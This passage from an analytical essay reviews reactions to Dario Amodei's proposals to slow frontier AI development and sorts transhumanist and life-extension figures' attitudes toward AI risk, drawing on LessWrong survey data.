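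Bostrom's timing models also allow for research to lower the risk, so Amodei's view is closer to them than it sounds. It differs in how low he thinks the risk can go. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, complains that Amodei asserts this optimism without arguing for it. Mowshowitz thinks Amodei has no choice, because Anthropic's strategy of staying near the front of the race and pulling its rivals towards better habits can be justified only by a belief that careful work can make the risk acceptable.

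In the sequel, Amodei also proposed a law that might require companies to wait 60 to 90 days before using a powerful new model to develop its successor. As an experiment, Anthropic would wait 14 days after training each model that advanced the frontier, and it had delayed the training of its next model by at least six weeks.

In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, Häggström (2026) was nearly speechless at Anthropic's commitment to wait 14 days. He had earlier compared the AI race to driving at 90 km/h in thick fog near the Grand Canyon, and Amodei's September proposal to slowing down to 50. He now thought 85 was closer, and his own advice was to stop the car. He supposes, for the sake of argument, that six more generations of Anthropic's models separate the start of runaway self-improvement from dangerous capabilities. Six waits of 14 days come to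 84 days, far short of the "extra year or two" that Amodei asked for in September. The law Amodei proposes, with waits of 60 to 90 days, might give him roughly that, since six of them would come to 12 to 18 months. Even that estimate is generous, because engineers could keep improving AI by other means during each wait.

Charlie Bullock of LawAI, a legal research organisation, liked the essay but did not trust Anthropic. He pointed out that the company had so far supported only one federal bill, which would have overridden some state AI laws and limited the government's power to block dangerous models. He predicted that Anthropic would keep opposing strong legislation, though he said he would love to be wrong. But Amodei has promised to make passing his proposals one of his top priorities.

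### Who answered the call

Other AI executives backed the September essay at once, as The New Indian Express reported in *Why tech leaders call for slower AI development worldwide*. Sam Altman of OpenAI agreed that "we need to pace the frontier". Demis Hassabis of Google said the essay "points towards the right path forward", and Elon Musk wrote that "Dario is right". More than 1,000 employees of leading AI companies, including Amodei, had signed a petition asking the American government to help slow automated AI development. President Trump replied that the only guardrail AI needed was a strong and smart president.

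None of the reactions in that article came from Aubrey de Grey, Humanity+, the US Transhumanist Party or anyone else speaking for life extension. A newspaper's choice of whom to quote is poor evidence of what those groups think, but it suggests that journalists did not regard them as parties to the dispute. The groups would have had reason to comment, since Amodei's proposal risked delaying cures that many of them are counting on.

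Goertzel's low estimate of the danger is his own and doesn't necessarily represent the views of Humanity+ members. Neither the Vitalist declaration nor Bryan Johnson's advice about AI supports pausing AI or speeding it up. David Wood hopes that longevity medicine will make AI developers less hurried, but this is his own hypothesis. De Grey's calculation of daily deaths could support either faster AI or more caution, so it doesn't establish a position.

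### People who fit several categories, or none

One person can hold more than one of the five attitudes because they concern different questions. Goertzel's view is about how likely a catastrophe is, the view attributed to Amodei in the typology is about how much risk is worth taking, and Page's is about what would count as a good outcome. Only the accelerationists and the advocates of a slowdown are defined by what they want developers to do. Prisco believes in machine succession and also wants acceleration, while Milan Ćirković combines the first attitude with sympathy for the third.

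Amodei takes the danger seriously, thinks the benefits justify building AI, and wants to build it more slowly. These beliefs are consistent, but they put him in two of the typology's categories. Moving him to "slow down or stop" would group him with Yudkowsky, whose main demand he calls undesirable. That category is too broad, since it includes both a proposal to wait 14 days and a call for a worldwide ban.

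Bostrom is also hard to place because he recommends both haste and a pause in his slogan "swift to harbor, slow to berth." Häggström, who was shocked by the paper, stresses that Bostrom still believed superintelligence could cause extinction and had not decided that AI should replace humanity. Bostrom had instead changed whose interests he included in his calculations.

It is more informative to ask each person how likely a catastrophe is, how fast research could make it less likely, whose lives count, and whether machines could be worthy successors. Yudkowsky and Amodei give very different answers to the first two questions. The forum essay in favour of acceleration differs from the longtermists mostly on whether machines could be worthy successors.

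### What surveys have measured

Very little of this rests on data about ordinary members of the movements. LessWrong, the rationalist community's forum, runs the best-known survey to cover both life extension and AI risk. More than 1,600 readers answered the 2013 edition, which included questions on whether they had signed up for cryonics and how likely it was that someone now alive would reach the age of 1,000 if no global catastrophe intervened. When asked which disaster was most likely to wipe out more than 90% of humanity before 2100, more readers chose an engineered pandemic than unfriendly AI.

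Totals like these don't show whether the readers who had signed up for cryonics worried about AI more or less than the rest. If they worried more, that could be because Yudkowsky had argued for both cryonics and AI safety on the same site. The survey also came nearly a decade before ChatGPT and had no question about whether anyone should pause AI. No published survey seems to have put that question to a representative sample of life-extension supporters.

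The common claim that longevity enthusiasts dismiss AI safety is therefore anecdotal. It comes largely from people such as a regular in longevity circles who found that attitude "exceedingly common" there. That person has presumably met many enthusiasts, but those who are excited about AI may talk about it more at meetings than those who are worried. Prisco's diagnosis of frightened atheists is also a personal impression.

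Researchers could test these impressions and Wood's hypothesis by surveying members of cryonics organisations and longevity groups. They could ask how likely members think AI is to kill everyone, how likely they think they are to reach escape velocity without superintelligence, and how many years they would be willing to wait for safer AI. If Wood is right, among people of the same age, those who expect more from ordinary medicine should accept a longer wait.
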